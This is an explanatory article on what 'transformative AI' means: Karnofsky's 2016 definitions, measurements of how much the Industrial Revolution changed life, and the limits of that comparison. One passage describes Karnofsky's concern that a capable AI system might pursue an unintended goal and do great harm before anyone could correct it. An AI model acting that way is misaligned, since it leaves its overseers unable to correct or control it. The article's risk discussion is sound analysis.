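# Transformative AI: what the term means and why it is measured against the Industrial Revolution

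## Where the term came from and what it was meant to do

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural revolution or the Industrial Revolution did. The agricultural revolution, which began roughly 10,000 years ago, turned hunter-gatherers into settled farmers. The Industrial Revolution was the move to mechanised industry, which historians usually date to Britain between about 1760 and 1830, and the lasting growth that followed. People who use the term often have particular effects in mind, such as much faster economic growth, mass unemployment, political upheaval or a leap in military power, but none of these is part of the definition.

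The term in this sense comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a blog post for the funder Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Karnofsky wrote it to help decide where to give money, which explains much about the definition.

### A funder's question

Open Philanthropy judged a cause partly by its importance, meaning how many people it affects and how deeply. It also practised what it called hits-based giving, accepting that many grants would fail for the chance that a few would achieve something enormous. So its staff routinely asked how large a cause's effect could be in the most extreme case. In United States policy, for example, they had looked at reforms that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

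Karnofsky thought even that scale might be too small for AI. He proposed starting from the most significant developments in history and asking whether anything in the field under review could compare. He expected the answer to be no for most causes, but thought there was a serious possibility that it was yes for AI. AI systems might transform the economy directly by outperforming people in a wide range of jobs, or they might contribute so much to science and engineering that some other transformative technology arrived far sooner than anyone expected.

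Karnofsky argued from history. The agricultural and industrial revolutions both seem to have come largely from new technologies and ideas, which people produced by applying their intelligence. The next step, which he left mostly implicit, is that machines might set off a similar change if they could supply that intelligence. He added that two such transitions had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate from, but they show that changes this large do happen.

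Open Philanthropy's earlier write-up, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concerned systems able to do many or all of the cognitive tasks that humans do. That framing can lead to a long argument about how closely a machine must resemble a person. Karnofsky wanted to set aside the parts that had no bearing on impact, including whether an AI might be conscious or have emotions.

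### The two definitions of 2016

Under Definition 1, which Karnofsky meant as a rough sketch of the concept, an AI counts as transformative if it sets off a transition that is "comparable to (or more significant than)" either of the two revolutions. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed Definition 2. An AI meets it by passing any one of three tests:

- The science test: AI systems could do, without human help, everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, and people come to credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
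- The jobs test: AI systems could do, without human help and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- The direct test: a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

The jobs test requires only ability, so a system could pass it in the laboratory before any firm had used it. The year the test refers to also matters, because a test based on the jobs people currently do would shift as machines took over tasks.

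The science test is also mainly about ability. Karnofsky pointed out that systems able to do research unaided might still work alongside human scientists, and might make faster progress that way. But the test requires a result too, because the technology that comes out of the research must be credited with a transition. The direct test and Definition 1 both depend on the transition itself.

Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, if AI could do most of the jobs of 2016 for the same cost as human workers, but governments banned it from most workplaces, it would meet Definition 2 without necessarily causing a transition. Conversely, AI might triple the speed of human physicists without being able to replace them, and the physicists might then invent an energy source so cheap that it remade the world economy. That AI would arguably have caused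 a transition, so it would meet Definition 1. But it would fail all three tests in Definition 2, because it could not have done the research alone, it could not do most jobs, and a power plant is not a technology with AI at its centre.

Karnofsky did not expect such gaps to matter much, and thought that anything meeting Definition 2 would "quite likely" meet Definition 1. This is a prediction about how societies take up new technology. He worked from Definition 2 wherever detail mattered, including in his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, so reading that figure as the chance of a new industrial revolution also depends on this prediction.

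### Ability and effect

The rival terms of the time all described what a machine can do. Karnofsky compared his own with three of them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. High-level machine intelligence is a term from surveys of AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom (2014) used it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* for a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

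Transformative AI need not be any of these. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that speeds up technology about as much as the Industrial Revolution did by reading the scientific literature, forming new hypotheses and designing experiments to test them. The same system might be unable to teach a class, negotiate a contract or manage a shop. It would then fall short of AGI and superintelligence and could not do the work of most professions, but it would change the world just as much. Karnofsky wanted to include such cases because their benefits and risks could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. His other reason was that they add to the ways a transition might come about, many of which do not require copying everything a human brain does.

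Conversely, Karnofsky noted that an AGI or even a superintelligence could fail the jobs test if it cost more to run than human workers cost to employ. He considered this a minor discrepancy, since computing tends to get cheaper fairly quickly.

The great advantage of defining AI by capability is that researchers can test a system without waiting to see how it affects society. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) defined AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split this into ten abilities worth 10% each and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. They noted that the score does not directly predict automation, and used a separate name, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically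 obsolete. They also declined to measure AGI by money, as OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly done with a threshold of $100 billion in profit, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

Surveys also distinguish what AI can do from whether it is adopted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) raised the threshold for high-level machine intelligence to doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." Whether AI is transformative under Definition 1, however, depends mostly on adoption.

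Events in 2026 showed the difference between the two kinds of definition. In September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) reported that AI had met some older definitions years before, while other researchers still found essential faculties missing. Two months after the September claims, *The Third Great Transition* (2026), by the growth economist Oded Galor, began from the puzzle that advances in AI had not accelerated aggregate productivity growth. A person could therefore believe, without contradiction, that AGI had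 arrived but transformative AI had not.

In Galor's theory, productivity growth can stay steady while AI capability climbs towards a threshold, beyond which AI innovates on its own and the economy grows much faster. If something like that is right, the absence of an effect today is weak evidence about the effect later. Defining transformative AI by its consequences captures what people care about, but it also means nobody can confirm that the definition applies until those consequences are well under way. Even then, historians may disagree about how much AI contributed.

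Usage has been loose from early on. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected four definitions of transformative AI. One of them, by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, defines it by capability, as AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, listed AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence as alternative names for powerful AI.

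Readers also tend to underestimate how large a change the term describes. Luke Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who met the 2016 definition without knowing Open Philanthropy's work misunderstood it. He attributes this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that business writers and others apply to much smaller changes. Open Philanthropy meant a change as large as the first Industrial Revolution.

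### Terms for measuring the change

Karnofsky gave no unit for "comparable". Economists have a few tools that help, and most later attempts to sharpen the definition lean on them.

Gross world product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It is the global counterpart of a country's gross domestic product, and some later definitions of transformative AI set a threshold for how fast it grows. An economy can produce more by using more workers and more capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. It can also produce more from the same workers and capital, because it has better technology or better organisation. Total factor productivity is a rough measure of that second source. Economists calculate it as a remainder:

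growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity

In an economy where a third of income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers, a year of 3% growth in capital and 1.5% growth in labour adds 2 percentage points to output growth. If output grew by 3%, growth in total factor productivity accounts for the remaining point. Because total factor productivity is calculated as a remainder, it also includes measurement errors and anything else the calculation leaves out.

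A general-purpose technology is one that starts with much room for improvement and eventually has many uses and wide spillovers into other parts of the economy. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observed that such technologies often raise productivity only after a long delay, once people have improved them and developed complementary inventions. This is one reason why a technology's impressive abilities can appear years before their measurable effects.

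Being a general-purpose technology is not enough to make AI transformative in Karnofsky's sense, nor is it strictly necessary. Electricity is an extremely general technology, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who later distinguished three levels of transformative change, argued that it did not by itself change civilisation as fundamentally as the agricultural revolution did. Nuclear weapons have almost no economic uses, yet they transformed warfare and the relations between great powers. The direct test in Definition 2 likewise allows for AI that has a narrow use but a very large effect.

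### A neutral term among worried people

Both definitions cover good and bad transitions. AI would qualify as transformative if it freed the world from disease and poverty, or if it helped a dictator subdue it. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that he expected the consequences of AI progress to be mostly positive, and mentioned faster medical diagnosis, safer roads and cheaper sustainable energy.

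The same post nevertheless explains why people worried about catastrophe adopted the term. Karnofsky saw two dangers that could become global disasters. Someone might misuse AI, or a powerful technology it had helped create, to seize or keep power. A capable system might also pursue a goal its designers hadn't intended and do great harm before anyone could correct it. He thought an accident on that scale was plausible only with some kinds of transformative AI and probably not very likely. But Open Philanthropy reasoned in terms of expected value, which weights the size of each outcome by its probability, so a small chance of a vast loss could outweigh a large chance of a moderate one. Karnofsky could think of no other development that was as likely to be so transformative on a similar timescale and also had such a gap between its best and worst outcomes.

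A donor's money would also go further on reducing the risks of AI, because few people worked on them, while companies and universities were already spending heavily on making AI more capable. Among the risks, he expected to give less attention to job losses, which seemed likely to develop gradually and were somewhat less neglected.

The term's neutral wording probably also helped. A researcher who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe can study transformative AI without conceding that it will, which would be harder if the name implied disaster.

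Funders and research groups concerned with AI risk then adopted the term. The Center for the Governance of AI reused Karnofsky's definition in 2018, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *Transformative AI*. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* pays mainly for work on catastrophic risk. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it expected AI to have an impact perhaps comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, but was not confident that it would go well. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI models to behave, says the company's mission is to ensure that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI".

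By 2026 the term had also spread well beyond that circle. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the main research network of American economists, published *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026). According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), Coefficient Giving itself was offering $10–30 million for work on global health "in an Era of Transformative AI", with attention to the benefits for people in poorer countries as well as the risks.

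## How much the Industrial Revolution changed, and how fast

Applying Karnofsky's definition requires knowing how big the Industrial Revolution was. Muehlhauser tried to measure this in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017) by comparing human well-being before and after. The study grew out of his work for Open Philanthropy, but he published it as a personal project and called its conclusions tentative.

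### Six measures of human life

Muehlhauser listed the parts of well-being that seemed most fundamental to him: how people feel about their lives, their health, their economic circumstances, their social relationships, and their power to live as they wish. He split the last of these into energy, technology and political freedom. For each one, he looked for a measure that scholars had estimated back to about 1000 BCE, then compared the years before 1760 with the years from 1800 to 2000.

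He found no usable long-run data on how people felt or on their social relationships, because researchers began measuring these only recently. He thought it was hard to guess how happiness had changed over time. People who live today in conditions like those before 1800 report much lower satisfaction than most, but people also get used to their circumstances, and people in the past may have too.

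That left six measures:

| Measure | What it stands for | Before the Industrial Revolution | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Health | About 25 to 30 years | About 36 years higher by 2000 |
| GDP per head | Economic circumstances | About $90 to $200 a year | $6,539 in 2000 |
| Extreme poverty | Economic circumstances | Nearly everyone | A steady fall from about 1820 |
| Energy captured per person | Energy | A very slow rise | A steep rise from just after 1800 |
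| War-making capacity | Technology | Tiny by modern standards | An enormous rise |
| Share of people in democracies | Political freedom | Under 1% in 1800 | A steep rise |

Life expectancy shows the scale of the change most clearly. The world average may have changed by as much as 5 years between 1000 BCE and 1760, and it has since risen by more than seven times that. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites an estimate that curing cancer completely would add 2.83 years to US life expectancy. Poverty fell just as drastically. Fewer than 10% of people now live in extreme poverty, according to a Hoover Institution essay.

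The historian Ian Morris estimated the figures for energy and war-making capacity, which cover the leading regions of East and West, not the whole world. Energy includes food, fuel and raw materials. War-making capacity is a score for the destructive power a society can bring to bear. Muehlhauser included it among his measures of well-being as a stand-in for technology in general, since a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods.

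Some of the flatness before 1800 comes from the way he drew the charts. He had no continuous early data for life expectancy and poverty, so he drew smooth, slowly changing lines to match what historians believe. His source on democracy starts in 1800, and he entered zero for every year before that. Better data would add bumps, but probably not large ones, because every source he saw put life expectancy in the ancient and medieval world below 45, often far below.

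Political freedom is the weakest of the six measures. Muehlhauser would have preferred to track the share of people who were not enslaved, but he lacked the data. Serfdom had replaced slavery in much of northern Europe long before 1760, while slavery was widespread in the Islamic world. Britain's campaign against slavery gained strength only around 1800. He couldn't tell whether a curve for slavery would have bent at the same time as the others.

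Muehlhauser also searched recorded history for other changes of this size, including disasters, and found none. By his estimates, the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, and the First World War and the 1918 influenza together killed about 4.1%. Neither seems to have changed any of the curves for long. With no precedent to go on, he guessed that he would start to worry seriously about a "reverse industrial revolution" if a catastrophe killed 15% of humanity within three decades. The agricultural revolution, which Karnofsky's definition also names, may have been comparable, but it happened before written records and Muehlhauser had too little data to say.

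The data show when life changed and by how much, but not why. Muehlhauser assumed for convenience that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of all six changes, and warned that this was "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove." Most of the measures changed course some decades after industry took hold in Britain. He suggested that industry needed time to spread abroad, then a few more decades in each country to improve most people's lives. Industry and democracy, for example, might instead share an earlier cause, in which case another industrial revolution would not necessarily bring a comparable political change.

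### A huge change at a modest yearly rate

The income figures come from the economist Brad DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (1998), which multiplies estimates of population by estimates of income per head. For the years since 1820, DeLong used national figures compiled by the economic historian Angus Maddison. He had almost no income data for earlier years, so he inferred income from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head, and DeLong assumed that a similar relationship had always held.

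In a 2014 reprint for Equitable Growth, he described this as a way to "make data up out of thin air," but defended it on the grounds that most people must have lived close to subsistence. People with plenty of food and land can double their numbers every generation, yet the world's population grew by only about 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345. Skeletal evidence supports him, since preindustrial men averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 today.

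DeLong also adjusted for new goods, which greatly affects the result. About three quarters of the world's spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and ordinary statistics capture little of the benefit of that wider choice. He therefore multiplied the growth since 1800 by four, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words. Muehlhauser's figures include this adjustment, but DeLong also published a series without it. The table gives the yearly growth that each series implies, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

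| Period | Income per head, with new goods | Income per head, without the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | $195 to $300, or 0.9% a year | $722 to $788, or 0.2% a year |
| 1850–1900 | $300 to $679, or 1.6% a year | $788 to $1,263, or 0.9% a year |
| 1900–2000 | $679 to $6,539, or 2.3% a year | $1,263 to $6,103, or 1.6% a year |
| 1800–2000 | 34 times higher, or 1.8% a year | 8 times higher, or 1.1% a year |

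In both series, the change was enormous in total but slow from year to year. Growth of 1.8% a year is hard to notice over twelve months, but it doubles income about every 39 years, or about five times in two centuries.

Total output grew faster than income per head because the population also rose, from about 900 million in 1800 to 6.3 billion in 2000. In DeLong's figures, gross world product grew by about 0.4% a year between 1500 and 1800. In the twentieth century it grew by 3.7% a year with the adjustment and 3.0% without it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra later based a definition of transformative AI on this roughly tenfold increase in the growth rate.

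Some historians think DeLong's early figures are too flat. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, written by an ancient historian, objects that a good deal of evidence contradicts his assumptions about life before 1800. Muehlhauser cites work suggesting that average incomes before industry ranged from subsistence to three times that level, even at the height of the Roman Empire. That variation hardly matters compared with a 34-fold rise but is not trivial compared with an eightfold one, though few societies came near the top of the range and none stayed there.

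### Britain during the Industrial Revolution

In Britain, where industrialization began, growth was slower than the word "revolution" suggests. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates that showed growth accelerating sharply. In 1992 Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley published new estimates that showed a more gradual acceleration, and later research has mostly supported theirs.

*Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) fits trend lines to yearly estimates of output from 1270 to 1913. It finds that output per person grew by 0.03% a year before 1663, by 0.84% from then until 1707, by 0.27% from 1707 to 1822, and by 1.03% after that. At these rates, output per person rose by about 28% between 1760 and 1830. An economist in 1830 looking only at British national income would have had little reason to think the country was in the middle of the largest change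 in recorded history.

The exact dates are somewhat uncertain. Crafts and Mills picked the breaks in the trend by eye, guided by a historical account, and an earlier statistical test by other researchers had put the upward shifts at 1582 and 1853. Crafts and Mills also took the output estimates as given, although a rival set based on incomes shows Britons no richer at the time of the Industrial Revolution than 400 years before.

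Broadberry (2022) found in *British Economic Growth and Development* that output per person grew slightly more slowly in the first half of the nineteenth century than it had in England in the decades after the Black Death or after the Civil War of the 1640s. In both earlier periods the population was falling, which left more land and equipment for each survivor. Crafts and Mills estimate that the Black Death raised output per person by about 36% in this way, but a country cannot keep getting richer by losing people. In the nineteenth century, Britain's output per person rose even though its population was growing rapidly. Growth in total output peaked at almost 2.3% a year in the 1850s, compared with well under 1% in the three centuries before 1800.

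Broadberry argues that Britain pulled ahead more because its economy seldom shrank than because it grew quickly. Output per person grew by an average of only 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, but bad years were rarer and milder than elsewhere, so Britain kept its gains.

Productivity had also begun to rise long before the factories. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) separated improvements in productivity from the effects of plague on wages. They found that productivity in England did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2% per decade until 1800 and 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. Much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution came instead from land becoming less important in production. The supply of land cannot grow with the population, so population growth is less of a drag when production depends less on land. If this is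 right, the start of the Industrial Revolution goes back to about 1600, and the classic dates of 1760 to 1830 mark when a slow process sped up.

The rest of the world industrialised later and unevenly. According to Broadberry, other economies in western Europe and North America caught up with British industry by the late nineteenth century, and the United States overtook Britain in income per head by the beginning of the twentieth. Life expectancy rose first in the countries that industrialised first, and much later in China and India. DeLong (2017), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, divides this history into a first stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and a second from 1870 to 2010, which set the pattern of modern life. The late spread of industrialisation explains why world growth in DeLong's earlier figures is fastest in the twentieth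 century, long after the Industrial Revolution itself.

### One break, several jumps or one long acceleration

Scholars broadly agree that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution. They disagree about whether this was a single break, the latest of several jumps, or part of an acceleration under way since prehistory. The answer affects how surprising another such change would be.

The idea of one long acceleration goes back to 1960, when the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues noticed that the world's population had grown faster the larger it became. They extended the curve and predicted, tongue in cheek, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation: more people have more ideas, which any number of people can use at once, and the resulting better techniques feed a still larger population.

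A short equation captures the claim:

growth rate = s × (size of the economy)^B

Here s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is 0, the economy grows at the same rate forever. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, which is about what Kremer found for population. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated B at 0.55 for gross world product since 10,000 BCE.

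If B is above 0, the equation predicts infinite output within a finite time. When B is 0.55, each doubling of the economy takes about 68% as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the second takes 683 and the third 467, and an infinite number of doublings fit into about 3,150 years. Roodman added random shocks to the equation, to allow for plagues and lucky inventions, and still got a median date of 2047 for infinite output. He took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and might one day surge or collapse, not as a literal prediction.

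Roodman's equation fits the long record well, but he found periods that it fits poorly. In his companion post, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. When he repeated this for later dates, output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even given the growth that had come before, while all four of his data points since 1990 were surprisingly low. So the nineteenth century looks like a real break even from a trend of steadily accelerating growth, and the recent past looks like a slowdown. One likely reason for the slowdown is that richer societies stopped having more children. The growth rate of the world's population peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, which weakens the step in Kremer's loop where more output leads to more people.

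The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) described history as a series of jumps between a few long periods, each with its own steady growth rate. A new way of making a living starts small inside the old economy, keeps growing at its own faster pace, and eventually dominates. In Hanson's preferred version, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy every 909 years, and the industrial economy every 6.3 years. This version matched the data much more closely than a simple accelerating curve, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%, although it also had more adjustable numbers, which helped it fit.

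Each of Hanson's modes was more than a hundred times faster than the last. He calculated that if the next jump were similar, the world economy would double about every two weeks. That forecast rests on a handful of past transitions, including the evolution of animal brains. His model also fits recent growth poorly. He estimated that industry would overtake the older mode in 2020, when his formula implies growth of about 5.5% a year, halfway between the two modes' rates. By Roodman's figures, the world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year.

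All these models depend on the same weak data. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seemed to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Other series offer little independent support. For the years before 1500, Maddison relied heavily on one 1978 population atlas, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson reports that Kremer used the same atlas, and DeLong took his population figures from Kremer. DeLong warned in 1998 that close agreement between such estimates did not show that they were correct.

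An error in a single population estimate can reverse the apparent trend in growth. In DeLong's table, the population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth speeds up from about 0.04% a year in the first period to 0.06% in the second. If the true figure for the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth slowed slightly instead.

Garfinkel concluded that the evidence fits a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a long acceleration in growth, and that the most reliable data sets are weak evidence against the acceleration. He also thought that Kremer's theory overstated how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. Above all, he stressed how little anyone knows about growth before 1500.

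Garfinkel's critics accepted much of this. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any value above 0 gives accelerating growth, but he conceded that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic." Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed that the figures for the first 1,500 years CE were probably too poor to use. He argued that discarding them weakens both sides' cases, because the slow growth of those centuries was also some of the main evidence against continuous acceleration. The better data since 1500 show growth speeding up over several centuries, and a model with a few separate periods of constant growth fits them poorly.

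On the evidence so far, a simple, unbroken curve from the first farmers to the present is the hardest of the three views to defend, since Roodman's tests count against it. A single break and a series of jumps are difficult to tell apart because the record contains only two or three candidate jumps. Karnofsky had relied on the long acceleration in his writing about AI, and in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, he still judged it a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data. The gains since 1800, which serve as the yardstick, are equally large under all three views, but the historical support for forecasting another leap differs. If growth has jumped several times, one more jump would continue a pattern, but if it has jumped only once, the case for another has to rest almost entirely on what AI can do.

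## Why the Industrial Revolution is the comparison, and where it misleads

People compare AI with the Industrial Revolution for different purposes. Some want a measure of how large AI's effects could be. Others want evidence that changes this large happen at all, or a rough idea of how often. Some believe AI would affect the economy much as nineteenth-century machines did, and some mainly want governments to prepare. The comparison works far better for some of these purposes than for others, and someone can accept it for one without accepting it for the rest.

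### A measure of size

Karnofsky's definition uses the Industrial Revolution only as a measure of size. Economists use it similarly but less exactly. In the introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal and colleagues write that the world may be on the threshold of its most consequential economic transformation "since the Industrial Revolution". AI could fit that description and still bring a much smaller change than the Industrial Revolution did. In the same paragraph, they suggest that the move from scarce to abundant intelligence may be the most significant economic transformation in human history, which would put it above both the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

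Their volume does not depend on either claim. The organisers of the September 2025 conference behind it asked contributors to assume that a very capable AI existed and to work out what would follow. They borrowed the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to describe millions of systems that match or beat the brightest people in nearly every field and work 10 to 100 times faster.

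Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *The Guardian* that the change from AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster", according to *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025). Crouse applied the remark to generative AI, which is already widely used, but in two other versions Hassabis was speaking of AGI. In one, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he said the change would unfold over a decade instead of a century. In the other, at Stanford in June 2026, he said only that AGI "could have" such an effect (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

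Hassabis did not say what he was measuring. British output per person rose by about 28% between 1760 and 1830, so ten times that rise in a tenth of the time would mean growth of about 21% a year for seven years. In DeLong's adjusted figures, world income per head rose 34-fold in two centuries, and ten times that in a tenth of the time would mean growth of about 34% a year for twenty years. The world economy has never come close to either rate. He probably meant that the change would be very large and very fast, and the number ten adds little to that.

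### The "fourth industrial revolution"

Many writers number industrial revolutions by their main technology. Kishtainy's list in *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, is typical: steam power drove the first, electricity the second from the late nineteenth century, and information and communications technology the third from the late twentieth. Kishtainy thinks AI may well be driving a fourth, as groundbreaking as the earlier ones.

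To count as another industrial revolution, AI would have to matter about as much as electricity or computers. Karnofsky's definition requires far more, which is why Muehlhauser had to clarify it. On Muehlhauser's charts of human well-being, the transition that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than anything people call the second or third.

Part of that difference arises because the charts show the whole rise up to 2000 as the effect of the Industrial Revolution, including whatever electricity and computers contributed. To match that rise, AI would have to equal the combined effect of steam, electricity, computers and everything else industrial societies have invented since about 1800.

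People still often use "revolution" in the smaller sense. The Catholic publisher Paoline, for example, presents Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI as a response to the "fourth industrial revolution". Readers therefore need context to tell whether a forecast of an "AI revolution" means something like the arrival of the personal computer or something like the end of farming as most people's occupation.

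### What two cases can show

The comparison works best as proof that technology can remake how most people live, because the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions both did. It doesn't show whether AI will cause the next such change, or when.

Turning the two cases into a rate is much harder. Two transitions in 10,000 years is one every 5,000 years, or a 0.4% chance in any twenty-year period. But with only two events, the 90% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in 28,000 years to one in 1,600, assuming the chance is the same every year. The twenty-year chance could therefore be anywhere from about 0.07% to 1.3%.

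The starting date matters even more. A count that begins with the first farmers has a transition at its very start. Counting from the origin of our species, roughly 300,000 years ago, lowers the chance of another transition within twenty years to about 0.01%. Counting only the last 300 years, which contain one transition, raises it to more than 6%, but the main reason to choose that period is that it includes the Industrial Revolution.

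All of these figures are below the 10% or more that Karnofsky gave in 2016 for transformative AI within the next twenty years. He hadn't derived his estimate from a count of revolutions, and the difference had to come from evidence about AI. A believer in the long acceleration could answer that the gaps between transitions are shrinking, so a constant rate is the wrong model. But that answer depends on the evidence for the acceleration, which is poor before 1500.

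A conditional argument avoids the problem. *The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) argues that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology. Such technologies typically bring broad economic, military and political changes, but gradually and at different times in different places. Garfinkel argues that if AI eventually replaced human labour in most fields, the change would be unusually profound, and its closest analogues would be the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He uses history to identify which past events such a change would resemble, not to estimate how likely it is, which counting past revolutions cannot settle.

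### Muscle and thought

Garfinkel's condition points to the similarity that many people find most persuasive, which is that AI would take over the work of minds as engines took over the work of muscles. In both cases a machine provides something that previously only living bodies could, and the economy no longer depends on how much of it those bodies can supply.

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a cycle of innovation. A powerful new technology supports a larger population and lets each person do more. This larger, more productive population then comes up with further innovations, which repeat the process. Until now, the cycle could move only as fast as humans could produce and apply ideas. AI that could do the thinking would remove that limit, because a developer can run as many copies of a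 trained system as the available computers allow, while a human engineer takes decades to raise and train.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution may understate AI's effects if AI can improve its own successors. Steam engines could drive pumps and looms, but they couldn't design better steam engines.

The same difference weakens the comparison's comforting prediction that people will find other work. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that when machines replaced muscle power, brain power took over, and asks what is left for brain power to do when machines replace that too. Past workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do, but no machine then could learn nearly every new task as well.

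The comparison also misleads by treating the Industrial Revolution as the work of one kind of machine. Kishtainy reports a finding by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. By then the classic period of the Industrial Revolution was over. Textile machinery, ironmaking, canals, banks and patent law had all developed alongside steam. Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution therefore means comparing one technology with many, and with the institutions that made them profitable.

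Kishtainy's article also gives a good reply, which is that each industrial revolution brought a new method of invention as well as new machines. In the first, people found better ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products. He thinks AI is also such a method, since it offers new ways of coming up with ideas. AI would then correspond to the inventive process that produced the steam engine, rather than to the engine itself, and it might produce its own cluster of technologies, as in Karnofsky's science test.

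This reply is stronger for technologies than for institutions. An AI could design a new reactor, but a regulator would still have to license it, investors would have to pay for it and a town would have to accept it.

### Whether AI must also be slow

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the slowness of past technological revolutions as the main lesson for AI. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word does not imply a minor effect.

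"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. Researchers first develop a capability, such as a language model. Companies then build products on it, such as a code editor. Early users work out what the products are good for and where they fail. Finally, firms, professions and sometimes laws have to change. Each stage can only move so fast, and faster progress in developing capabilities does little to speed up the final stage.

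Electricity is their main example. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises figures from the economic historian Paul David that show how long the later stages can take. In 1899, nearly twenty years after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Factories took about forty years from the start of the electrical age to adopt electricity widely. The large gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had reorganised production around the new motors.

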